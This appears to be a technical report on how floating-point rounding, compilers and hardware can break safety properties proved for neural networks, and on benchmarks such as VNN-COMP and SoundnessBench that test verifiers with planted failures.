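# Benchmarks for whether a neural network's software and hardware keep its proven safety properties

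## The network that is proved safe and the network that runs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible action. Some networks are being considered for use in aircraft and cars, where a wrong output can kill people, so researchers have built tools that prove statements about a network for a whole range of inputs at once. These proofs usually apply to a mathematical function over the real numbers, with exact arithmetic. But the aircraft runs a compiled program on a chip that rounds almost every number it computes. This report covers benchmarks, or sets of test problems with fixed scoring rules, that could show whether a property proved for the function also holds for the program.

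### Networks and safety properties

A network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input: f(x) = ℓₙ(… ℓ₂(ℓ₁(x)) …). A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (weights), adds more fixed numbers (biases) and applies an activation function to each result. Much verification work uses the ReLU, max(0, v), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts after training ends.

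A safety property is a requirement that, for every input in a given set, the network's output lies in an allowed set. Programmers call the input condition a precondition and the output condition a postcondition.

The field's oldest standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It used a lookup table to map sensor measurements to advice, but the table took more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and produces a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

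*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. The precondition puts the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (nearly opposite). It also requires the aircraft to be flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The paper's tool, also called Reluplex, proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

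The other very common property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of a chosen input c. Katz and colleagues found that changing each number in one input to an ACAS Xu network by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changes of at most 0.025 could not.

### Proving a property, and why it is hard

A network verifier takes a network and a property and tries to return either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. Often it runs out of time and returns neither. The leading tools start with the lowest and highest value of each input and compute lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the outputs. If the output bounds fall inside the allowed set, the property holds. If they are too loose to tell, the tool splits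 the problem, for instance into the case where some ReLU's input is negative and the case where it isn't, and tries again on each part.

Verification is slow because of the splitting. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and the question becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, has 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

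Katz and colleagues argued that the general problem is NP-complete, by building networks out of logic puzzles. The puzzle is 3-SAT: given a list of clauses, each of which joins three yes/no variables (or their negations) with "or", can one choose values that make every clause true? Write yes as 1 and no as 0. Then a single ReLU computes a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's y is 1 if at least one of its three q's is 1, and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds the y's, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. So a tool that could always decide whether the output reaches that total could also solve 3-SAT.

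The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, had gaps. Showing that the problem is in the class NP requires a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed the input itself, but didn't show that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead, and also repaired the part of the argument that turns yes and no into real numbers. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

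NP-completeness rules out a method that runs in polynomial time on every instance, unless P = NP, but it does not establish that exponential time is necessary. Many computer scientists used to assume that 3-SAT requires exponential time, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) (Aaronson, 2026). Worst-case running time is also a poor guide to running time on typical instances. For example, Reluplex needed 52,080 case splits and under eight hours in total for property 3 on all 42 networks.

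Since 2020, the builders of these tools have compared them at an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks, with 186 instances limited to 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck, which a two-person team produced in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, finished close behind.

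### Rounding

So far, this report has treated the network as a function over the real numbers, but digital chips can represent only finitely many numbers. A floating-point number has the form s · 2ᵉ, where s and e each have a limited number of binary digits. The default in machine learning is the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, which has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent e and 23 for the digits of s. The 64-bit format has 11 bits for e and 52 for the digits of s. Representable numbers are close together near zero and farther apart as they grow. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16, and twice that between 16 and 32. By 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), the spacing has grown to 2. When an exact result falls between two neighbours, the chip rounds it to one of them, normally the nearer.

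This makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The same sum gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, but the problem returns with larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in which 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 in 64 bits, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums. A neuron deep inside an ACAS Xu network adds fifty products and a bias, and over the real numbers the order of those additions doesn't affect the result.

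*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding can also break a property, using the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the reals, this function never decreases, because its slope, 1/(1 + |x|)², is always positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its computed value is slightly lower at 15.00000286 than at 15.

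| | x = 15 | x = 15.00000286, exact | x = 15.00000286, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + \|x\| | 16 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 |
| x/(1 + \|x\|) | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 | 0.93749994 |

The error comes from the addition. Both inputs are representable, but adding 1 takes the larger one past 16, where the spacing between representable numbers doubles, and the sum falls exactly halfway between two of them. The tie-breaking rule rounds it up, which makes the denominator slightly too big and the quotient too small, so the larger input produces the smaller output. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop about twice as large for another pair of inputs, 15.0000124 and 15.0000219.

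A drop of 0.00000006 is harmless by itself. Whether many such errors add up to a wrong advisory depends on the rest of the program and is hard to judge by eye. Mishandled numbers have caused disasters in other software; Manino and colleagues cite a $370 million rocket lost in flight after a type-conversion error.

### From trained weights to a chip

Suppose a developer has just trained a network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The weights are 32-bit numbers, and a verifier can read each one as an exact real number, so no precision has been lost yet.

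The network is usually then converted to a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), the format that current verifiers expect. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, so it can introduce mistakes. The file records the operations and their weights but leaves some details undefined, including the order of the additions.

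Then either a runtime library reads the file and calls ready-made routines, or a converter turns it into a program, often in C. This step can change the formulas. A runtime may fuse a convolution with the normalisation layer that follows it. It may compute the convolution with an explicit loop, as a matrix multiplication, or by the Winograd or Fourier method. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in which the choice among these methods on a graphics processor (GPU) was not deterministic. A programmer can write the sigmoid activation as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) or as 0.5 · tanh(0.5x) + 0.5, which are equal over the reals but can round differently. The functions exp and tanh come from a mathematical library, and mainstream libraries only approximate the correctly rounded value.

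The compiler turns the code into machine instructions. Machine learning compilers, such as XLA, also choose the algorithm for an operation according to the computational load, so the same code can produce different sequences of roundings.

Finally, the chip can affect the result. Specialised accelerators often use 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Processors with many parallel units split a long sum into pieces and may combine them in a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues therefore write the running network as a function of the input and its deployment environment, meaning everything else that affects the computed result: number format, order of operations, libraries, compiler and chip. If the environment is not deterministic, one input has a set of possible outputs.

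The 6% difference in accuracy that Cordeiro and colleagues quote covers a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing, so it is weak evidence of how much arithmetic alone matters in practice. A small experiment from the 2023 *NeuroCodeBench* lecture is more relevant. Manino and colleagues took a VNN-COMP instance, a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, on which five verifiers had returned a counterexample. They converted the network to C, compiled it and ran the counterexamples, none of which violated the property. The experiment covered only one network, and the errors were harmless false alarms. A "safe" verdict that the running program violates would be much worse, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite examples of that too.

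They call the underlying problem the implementation gap. In their account, a verifier proves a property of f\*, the ONNX version of a network. ONNX provides no way to translate f\* back into the original implementation f, yet most publications on verification tacitly assume that the guarantee extends to f. More generally, the gap is the difference between the reference model, the idealised network (usually defined over the real numbers) for which the property was established, and the implementation, the code and hardware that compute the network in use. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not close this gap. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier computing with full precision still proves a fact about the reference model, unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

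### What a benchmark can grade

A benchmark can test whether a network with a proven property keeps that property in a particular deployment environment. It can also test the verifier, by giving it problems and counting the wrong answers. The two are easy to confuse because verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex did its calculations in 64-bit floating point for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the working equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶, but the Reluplex paper acknowledges that this did not guarantee correct verdicts. A verifier can therefore be wrong about the reference model, and even a correct verdict about that model may not hold for the implementation.

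VNN-COMP grades verification tools, using instance files that can declare a number type, such as 32-bit floating point, but do not specify the order of operations, the compiler or the chip. A "safe" verdict therefore cannot be about any particular deployment. Implementation details still affect the grading when tools disagree. The right answer to most instances is not known beforehand, so a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the input meets the precondition and the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is accepted and any "safe" verdict on that instance is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but other tools' "safe" verdicts also stand. In effect, the organisers use a finite-precision program to settle disputes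 about a real-valued function. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline counterexamples may change status with the details of execution, and they describe the rule as a compromise.

Some benchmarks need no referee because their makers know the answers in advance. SAT ReLU, one of the 30 benchmarks, encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable. SoundnessBench, another of the 30, includes counterexamples that its makers planted where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Both test whether a verifier is right about the reference model. NeuroCodeBench, a collection of C programs, similarly tests software verifiers, which analyse program code together with its exact arithmetic. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The number of these errors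 ranged from 1 for the winner to 955 for Agate, a newcomer whose author partly blamed a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

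## What it means for an implementation to preserve a safety property

Suppose a verifier has proved a safety property of a reference model, and a developer has compiled the network for a particular chip. Whether the compiled program counts as "the same network" depends on the standard of comparison. Researchers use at least five standards, and only one of them is whether the safety property still holds.

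### Five standards

Let f be the reference model, r the implementation and D the set of inputs that the safety property covers.

Bit-exact equality requires r to return the same bits as the reference for every input in D. A function over the real numbers has no bits, so in practice this standard compares r with a trusted program. The main difficulty is that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. *CertiSum* (2026), which is about training networks with identical results on different machines, distinguishes two remedies. The first is to fix the order, which makes a program repeatable, but two programs that fix different orders can still return different bits. The second is to add in a register wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding and round once at the end, which gives the same bits in any order.

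Bounded deviation requires r(x) to be within ε of f(x) for every input in D. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its 4-bit version takes whole numbers from 0 to 15 as inputs. At the input (9, 6), the reference model computes 0.192 and the 4-bit version computes 0.125. The difference of 0.067 is the largest among the nine inputs within one step of (9, 6), so it is a deviation bound for that region.

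Equal predicted class requires f and r to have the same winning output for every input in D, even if their scores differ. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with one network that outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another that outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). Both networks predict the second class because it has the highest score in each output.

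Preservation requires every output of r on D to lie in the allowed set. The property was first established for f, but preservation does not require r's outputs to match or approximate f's.

Equal failure rate requires r to fail on the same share of sampled inputs as f does. A failure can be a violation of the safety property or just a wrong answer. If failures are wrong answers, this is the usual comparison of test accuracy.

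| Standard | Inputs it covers | Does it guarantee preservation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact equality | all of D | only if the trusted program has the property |
| Bounded deviation | all of D | only if ε is smaller than the margin |
| Equal predicted class | all of D | only if the property depends on the class alone |
| Preservation | all of D | yes, by definition |
| Equal failure rate | a sample | no |

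### Which standard implies which

Bit-exact equality with a trusted program, such as PyTorch, is the strictest standard and implies the others. However, a program that matches PyTorch bit for bit also reproduces its rounding errors, and a proof about the real-valued network does not account for these errors. A separate proof is therefore needed to show that the trusted program has the safety property.

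Bounded deviation, where each score changes by at most ε, does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 can change order if each can move by 0.02. The class is certain to stay the same only if the top score leads by more than 2ε, because it can fall by ε while the second-highest rises by ε. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports networks that stay within ε of each other and still disagree on the class. It also proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different classes is NP-complete, as is finding a violation of an ordinary safety property. Earlier work had shown that finding a violation of bounded deviation is NP-complete too. Testing for equivalence instead of safety therefore doesn't make the problem easier.

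Requiring the same predicted class is also often too strict. Teuber and colleagues study networks after pruning (the removal of some weights), which always changes some decisions, so proving that the classes match over a large region is usually impossible. They require agreement only where the reference model is confident. Many classifiers convert their scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^zᵢ by the sum of these terms over all classes. If class i has confidence of at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this margin is about 2.2, so the predicted class stays the same if every score changes by less than 1.09.

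If two networks assign the same class to every input, any property that depends only on the class carries over from one to the other. Local robustness and property 3 of ACAS Xu are examples. A property that limits the size of a score may not carry over, because the networks' scores can differ greatly even when their classes match.

If "failure" means violating the property, preservation implies an equal failure rate on any sample from D, because both rates are zero. Preservation implies none of the other standards. For example, Property 3 only forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the lowest score. If conversion changes the advisory for some input from weak left to strong left, the outputs and the predicted class differ, but the property still holds. A benchmark that required either to match would reject this implementation, although it is safe in the sense that the verifier proved.

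An equal failure rate implies nothing about the inputs outside the sample. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1,000, whose output must never be negative. The reference model always outputs 5. A faulty version outputs

5 − max(0, x − 540) + 2·max(0, x − 550) − max(0, x − 560)

which is 5 almost everywhere but dips between 540 and 560 and reaches −5 at x = 550. Let the test set be 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. The two networks agree on all eleven test inputs, bit for bit, since every number involved is a small integer that 32-bit arithmetic represents exactly. Only the reference model has the property. A denser test set would catch this particular dip, but a network with five or 784 inputs has far more room to hide one.

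### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues turn preservation into a precise problem. They first add a layer to the classifier that subtracts each class's score from the score of the correct class, so that "the class is correct" becomes "no output is negative". The usual verification problem is then to prove f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D, where θ stands for the weights and biases. The deployed version is to prove

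for every x in D ∩ X and every z in r(x; θ, E): z ≥ 0.

Here E is the deployment environment and X is the set of inputs that E can represent. For each input, the implementation r returns the set of all outputs with probability above zero. The definition ignores how likely each output is, so if a chip adds numbers in an order that makes the result negative, even once in a billion runs, the implementation is unsafe. Running each test input once checks only one output from each set.

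In practice, the size of these sets depends on the software. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the software and the input shapes normally determine the order of additions on a GPU. The exception is code that lets parallel units add to a shared total as they finish, which makes the order vary between runs. A developer who avoids such code and keeps everything else constant can reduce each set to one output. The remaining difficulty is finding out which order the machine uses, since an ONNX file does not record it. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations within a tolerance, cites FPRev, a tool that works out the order by measurement.

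Neither the original property nor its deployed version implies the other. The deployed version covers fewer inputs, because D contains real numbers that no chip can receive. Rounding can also turn a slightly negative output into zero, so an implementation can satisfy the condition at an input where the reference model violates it.

"Sound" can therefore mean two things. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its "safe" verdicts are always true of the reference model, and practical soundness if they are always true of the implementation in its deployment environment. Practical soundness is harder to achieve, as ordinary attack software shows. This software runs the deployed program to search for violations. If it reports "safe" whenever it finds none, it will never report a violation in a safe network, but it will also report "safe" for any unsafe network whose violations it misses.

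### Why interval bounds depend on the order of additions

Many verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues analyse this method, called interval arithmetic, on the simplest case, a sum of known constants. Every network contains such sums, so a failure of the method on them also affects networks.

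They show that the interval always contains the exact sum, and also the rounded sum that a chip gets if it adds in the same order as the verifier. At each addition, if the chip's two inputs lie inside the verifier's two intervals, the chip's rounded result lies between the sum of the lower bounds rounded down and the sum of the upper bounds rounded up. So interval bounds are practically sound if the order is known and the verifier follows it using the chip's number format.

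A verifier's intervals are not sound in general if the order of addition is unknown. For example, the numbers 1, 1 and 2²⁴ (16,777,216) can have different sums in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly 16,777,218 without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A chip that starts with the large number loses each 1 to rounding and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

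Some verifiers widen each interval to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues defeat this safeguard by using nine ones instead of two. The verifier adds the ones first, so even with the allowance its lower bound stays above 2²⁴, the value the chip computes.

Computing the lower bound in the order that gives the smallest result might repair the method, but sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find that order. In the example with two ones, adding from smallest to largest gives the larger of the two results. Adding from largest to smallest fails for 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25. Each addition of 1.25 rounds up to a step of 2, so the total is 2²⁴ + 6. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and the total rounds to 2²⁴ + 4. Trying every order is infeasible, because a neuron that adds fifty products and a bias can do so in about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order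 that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. Kao and Wang proved in 2000 that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

These results are narrower than the title of the paper, *No Soundness in the Real World*, suggests. They show that following one arbitrary order is not enough. They don't rule out a looser bound that holds for all orders at once, and numerical analysts have long had one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses it for neural networks. If a neuron adds n products, the rounding error is at most

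((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

whatever the order, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. (A tiny extra term covers results close to zero.) For the numbers 1, 1 and 2²⁴ this allows an error of about 3, so the bounds run from roughly 16,777,215 to 16,777,221 and include the chip's answer. The formula assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest number and that nothing overflows. The price is a wider interval, and whether a proof can afford it depends on the margin.

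### An error budget

Suppose an output z must never be negative, and a verifier has proved that z ≥ 0.50 for the reference model over all of D, which leaves a margin of 0.50. The developer then converts the network to another format, quantises it and runs it on a chip. Each step has a proven limit on how much it can change z.

| Step | Largest possible shift | Lowest possible z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
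| Proof about the reference model | | 0.500 |
| Conversion | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Quantisation | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Rounding on the chip | 0.001 | 0.149 |

The shifts add up to at most 0.351, so the property still holds with a margin of 0.149. The implementation's outputs may be quite different from the reference model's, but establishing that the property holds doesn't require knowing the difference at any particular input.

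If quantisation can move z by up to 0.60, the lower bound falls to −0.151 and the proof fails. The network may still be safe, because the worst shifts from the three steps may never occur at the same input, some of them may push z upwards, and 0.60 may be an overestimate. The developer can look for a tighter bound, verify the quantised network directly, or search for an input at which the running program outputs a negative number, though only the search can show that the implementation is unsafe.

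Each limit in the budget must hold for every input in D, so the largest shift seen on a test set is not enough. Each limit must also apply to the network that the previous step produced. The limits add up across steps, and Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalence is not transitive. If each of five conversion steps passes a check with a tolerance of 0.10, the final network can differ from the original by as much as 0.50.

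Whether the limits are enough also depends on which quantities they cover. If the property compares two scores and each can move by 0.351, their difference can move by 0.702, which is more than the margin. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bound the shift only for the predicted class, which isn't enough to show that the class stays the same, because a competing score may rise.

Murray uses a budget of this kind to prove local robustness for 32-bit networks. The certifier runs the network on an input x and measures the winner's lead m over a competitor. It certifies x against that competitor if

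m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

In this formula, ε is the distance within which the class must not change, and L limits how fast the lead can shrink over the real numbers as the input moves away from x. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, where the certifier measured the lead, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at whichever nearby input the network later receives. The section on proofs that allow for rounding explains how to calculate these bounds and how much computation that takes.

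### What a benchmark should score

Developers usually judge a converted or quantised network by how much accuracy it loses on average. This is a poor measure of preservation, partly because new correct answers offset new errors. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) splits the changed answers of a quantised language model into drops, which only the original model got right, and leapfrogs, which only the quantised model got right. If 100 out of 1,000 answers change, with 50 drops and 50 leapfrogs, accuracy stays the same. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models that are each right half the time on a yes/no task could even disagree on every question.

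Counting the changed answers would fix that problem, but the count would still cover only the test inputs, while a safety property also covers the inputs around them. Zhang and colleagues quantised a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.92% to 96.77% with 8 bits and 96.38% with 4 bits. They then checked robustness in 90 regions around 30 test images. The 4-bit version was less robust than the 8-bit one, and the difference grew with the size of the region. Because they tested only one small network on a few images, the result is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

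Murray deliberately built a clearer example, also with a digit classifier, by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and giving the output layer biases that cancel the addition. Over the real numbers, this makes almost no difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output layer adds huge numbers, and its deviation from the real-valued result grows about a million times. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, too little to alert anyone. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network puts in a different class, so their certificates are false.

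The same search on three ordinarily trained networks found no false certificate for any test image at the usual distances. Rounding errors in such networks are tiny compared with the margins. This is reassuring about 32-bit arithmetic, but it also means a verifier that ignores rounding could get a perfect score on a benchmark made only of such networks.

Average deviation has a related weakness, because it ignores the margin at each input and whether the shift is towards or away from a violation. A shift of 0.30 is harmless when the margin is 0.50 but may cause a violation when the margin is 0.10. Whether the property is preserved depends on the worst shift towards a violation, compared with the margin at the same input.

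So a benchmark of deployed networks should specify a deployment environment and score each property separately over its whole input set. "Preserved" should require a proof that covers every output possible in that environment, and "violated" should require an input that breaks the property when someone runs the actual program. Everything else is unresolved, and counting it as either safe or unsafe would hide how much is unknown. When a budget is enough to prove preservation, the benchmark should also publish the remaining margin (0.149 in the example), so that developers know how much a later change of compiler or chip may move the outputs before the proof has to be redone.

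A benchmark of verifiers needs the same three outcomes with different penalties. An answer of "unknown" is unhelpful, but a false certificate is worse because it can lead an engineer to believe that a dangerous network is safe. VNN-COMP's scoring already reflects this difference, but its instances would also have to specify a deployment environment to measure practical soundness.

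## Test networks that pass verification and fail when deployed

At VNN-COMP, a "safe" verdict normally stands unless another tool finds a counterexample, which may not happen on hard problems. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou returned "safe" for every instance of one benchmark, and no participant could refute it. The verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to build networks with known failures. If the builder has put a violation into the network, the builder knows that a "safe" verdict is wrong even if no tool can find the violation.

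### Planting a failure

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but correctly classify the inputs around them. They then attacked each network with standard search software, including one method with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded every planted failure in a region where the software found a violation, which left 206. Each network also came with ten ordinary instances, so that a developer could not assume every instance was unsafe.

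The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. On one network with nine planted failures, α,β-CROWN and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, returned "safe" for all nine in one of their two settings. Both used the same library to compute bounds, and the library mishandled a layer that averages neighbouring values by treating the averaging window as if it always moved by its own width. The developers fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou also returned false verdicts, for reasons that remain unknown.

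VNN-COMP adopted SoundnessBench but dropped its ordinary instances in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every remaining instance had a counterexample. A developer who knows this can avoid penalties on the benchmark by never answering "safe". The 2026 organisers, Ladner and colleagues, plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, instead of relying on disagreements between tools.

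SoundnessBench tests verifiers on the reference model. In training, Zhou and colleagues aimed for the wrong class to lead by about 0.01 at each planted input. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would normally change the scores of such a small network by far less, so the failure should occur on any machine. To test practical soundness, the builder needs a failure that occurs in only some deployment environments.

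### Two earlier attacks on MIPVerify

The first work on such failures looked for inputs that exposed them, instead of building test networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that turns a safety property into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Jia and Rinard took ordinary image classifiers and darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. MIPVerify also supplied the nearby image on which the correct class had the smallest lead. Their program then changed small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and kept the changes that reduced the lead as PyTorch computed it. If the lead became negative, the classifier had misclassified the image and MIPVerify's "safe" verdict was false.

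This succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which paired each of 64 images with each of five PyTorch convolution routines. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds more, accounted for 32 of the successes, and the other four routines accounted for between 8 and 18 each. So the same network, with the same image and proof, could be safe with one routine and unsafe with another.

These images are rare, because Jia and Rinard tuned them to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds kept it from wrongly certifying them. Jia and Rinard then designed a network that CROWN verified as safe, even though all five routines misclassified a nearby input.

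Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed networks, but relied on rounding inside MIPVerify's solver. Their simplest network sorts a single number between 0 and 1 into one of two classes, and both classes occur. They tried 8,500 settings of the network's parameters with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and every time MIPVerify wrongly reported that all inputs get the same class.

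This was a failure of theoretical soundness, since MIPVerify was wrong about the reference model too. But it showed that an obvious defence against the earlier attack, demanding a slightly larger margin, does not always work. In Jia and Rinard's hardest successful case, the correct class led by only 0.00032 before the random search began. In Zombori and colleagues' networks, one lost digit switches the output between two very different values, so a small extra margin does not help. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

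### Failures that depend on the environment

Szász and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 attack, built networks that test practical soundness directly. The networks use sums whose results depend on the machine that computes them. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit, so a network whose answers depend on this sum can be correct in one format and wrong in the other.

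Other sums show the order in which the numbers were added. In slides about the work, Szász (2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic that also shows why a verifier may or may not detect the effect of the order. The example adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order of additions | Computed sum | Interval a verifier gets in this order |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ first, then the ones | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
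| 2⁵³ between the ones | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| The ones first, then 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that starts with the large number gets an interval containing both possible results, so it would detect a network that fails at either. A verifier that adds the ones first misses a failure at 2⁵³, as in the earlier 32-bit example.

The host network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, with 98.11% accuracy. Szász and colleagues made five test networks, including one whose failure depends on precision and three whose failures depend on the order of additions. They ran these in eight environments: two software libraries, each on a CPU and a GPU, with two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). They also ran ten configurations of existing verifiers on the networks, using 100 images.

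In environments that triggered the failure, accuracy fell to 0.11%. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so these networks were wrong almost every time. The verifiers did badly:

| What triggers the failure | Configurations that caught it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 10 | 0 |
| Order of additions, middle case | 4 | 6 |
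| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 | 10 |

MIPVerify and MN-BaB, another verifier, caught the Order1 network only because their own arithmetic happened to trigger its failure. Neither analyzed other orders of addition. They could have missed the failure if the network's builder had chosen a different trigger or the verifier's developers had changed a library. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs several triggers for each network, so that no single order of additions catches them all.

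The benchmark also needs cases where "safe" is the correct answer, because otherwise a tool that reports every case as unsafe would get a perfect score. The test networks could provide these cases, because each network is safe in one environment and unsafe in another. A verifier that ignores the environment must give the same answer for both, so it will get one of them wrong.

A tool could also cheat by recognising the planted part, which Szász and colleagues acknowledge is easy to spot in their networks. It could reject any network with suspicious weights and score well without modelling the arithmetic. Rejecting such networks might be a sensible precaution in practice, but the score would be weak evidence that the tool's other "safe" verdicts hold after deployment.

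The results are strong evidence against the claim that these verifiers are practically sound, since a single false certificate refutes it. They don't indicate how often rounding breaks a proof for a network trained without any intent to fool the verifier.

### Should a failure count if no tested environment triggers it?

None of the eight environments triggered the hardest ordering case, and the network worked normally in all of them. Yet in the experiment's results, all ten configurations count as having missed a failure. One could object that a "safe" verdict was correct in every environment tested.

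Szász and colleagues answer that another environment could perform the additions in the order that triggers the failure. Zombori and colleagues had already pointed out that a dishonest supplier could choose such an order. Whoever submits a network for certification may also control how it runs afterwards, and a verifier that examines only the network's structure doesn't restrict the order of additions.

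Existing verifiers return "safe" without conditions, so a benchmark should count it as an error when they miss a failure that is possible but has not been seen on a real machine. It should report these errors separately from missed failures that did occur on a real machine. If a verifier limited its verdict to one named library on one named CPU, a failure that never occurs there would not make the verdict wrong.

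A benchmark builder could also demonstrate the failure by supplying a short program that adds the numbers in the order that triggers it. The environment would be contrived, but anyone could run the program and see the network fail.

### Why no list of environments is complete

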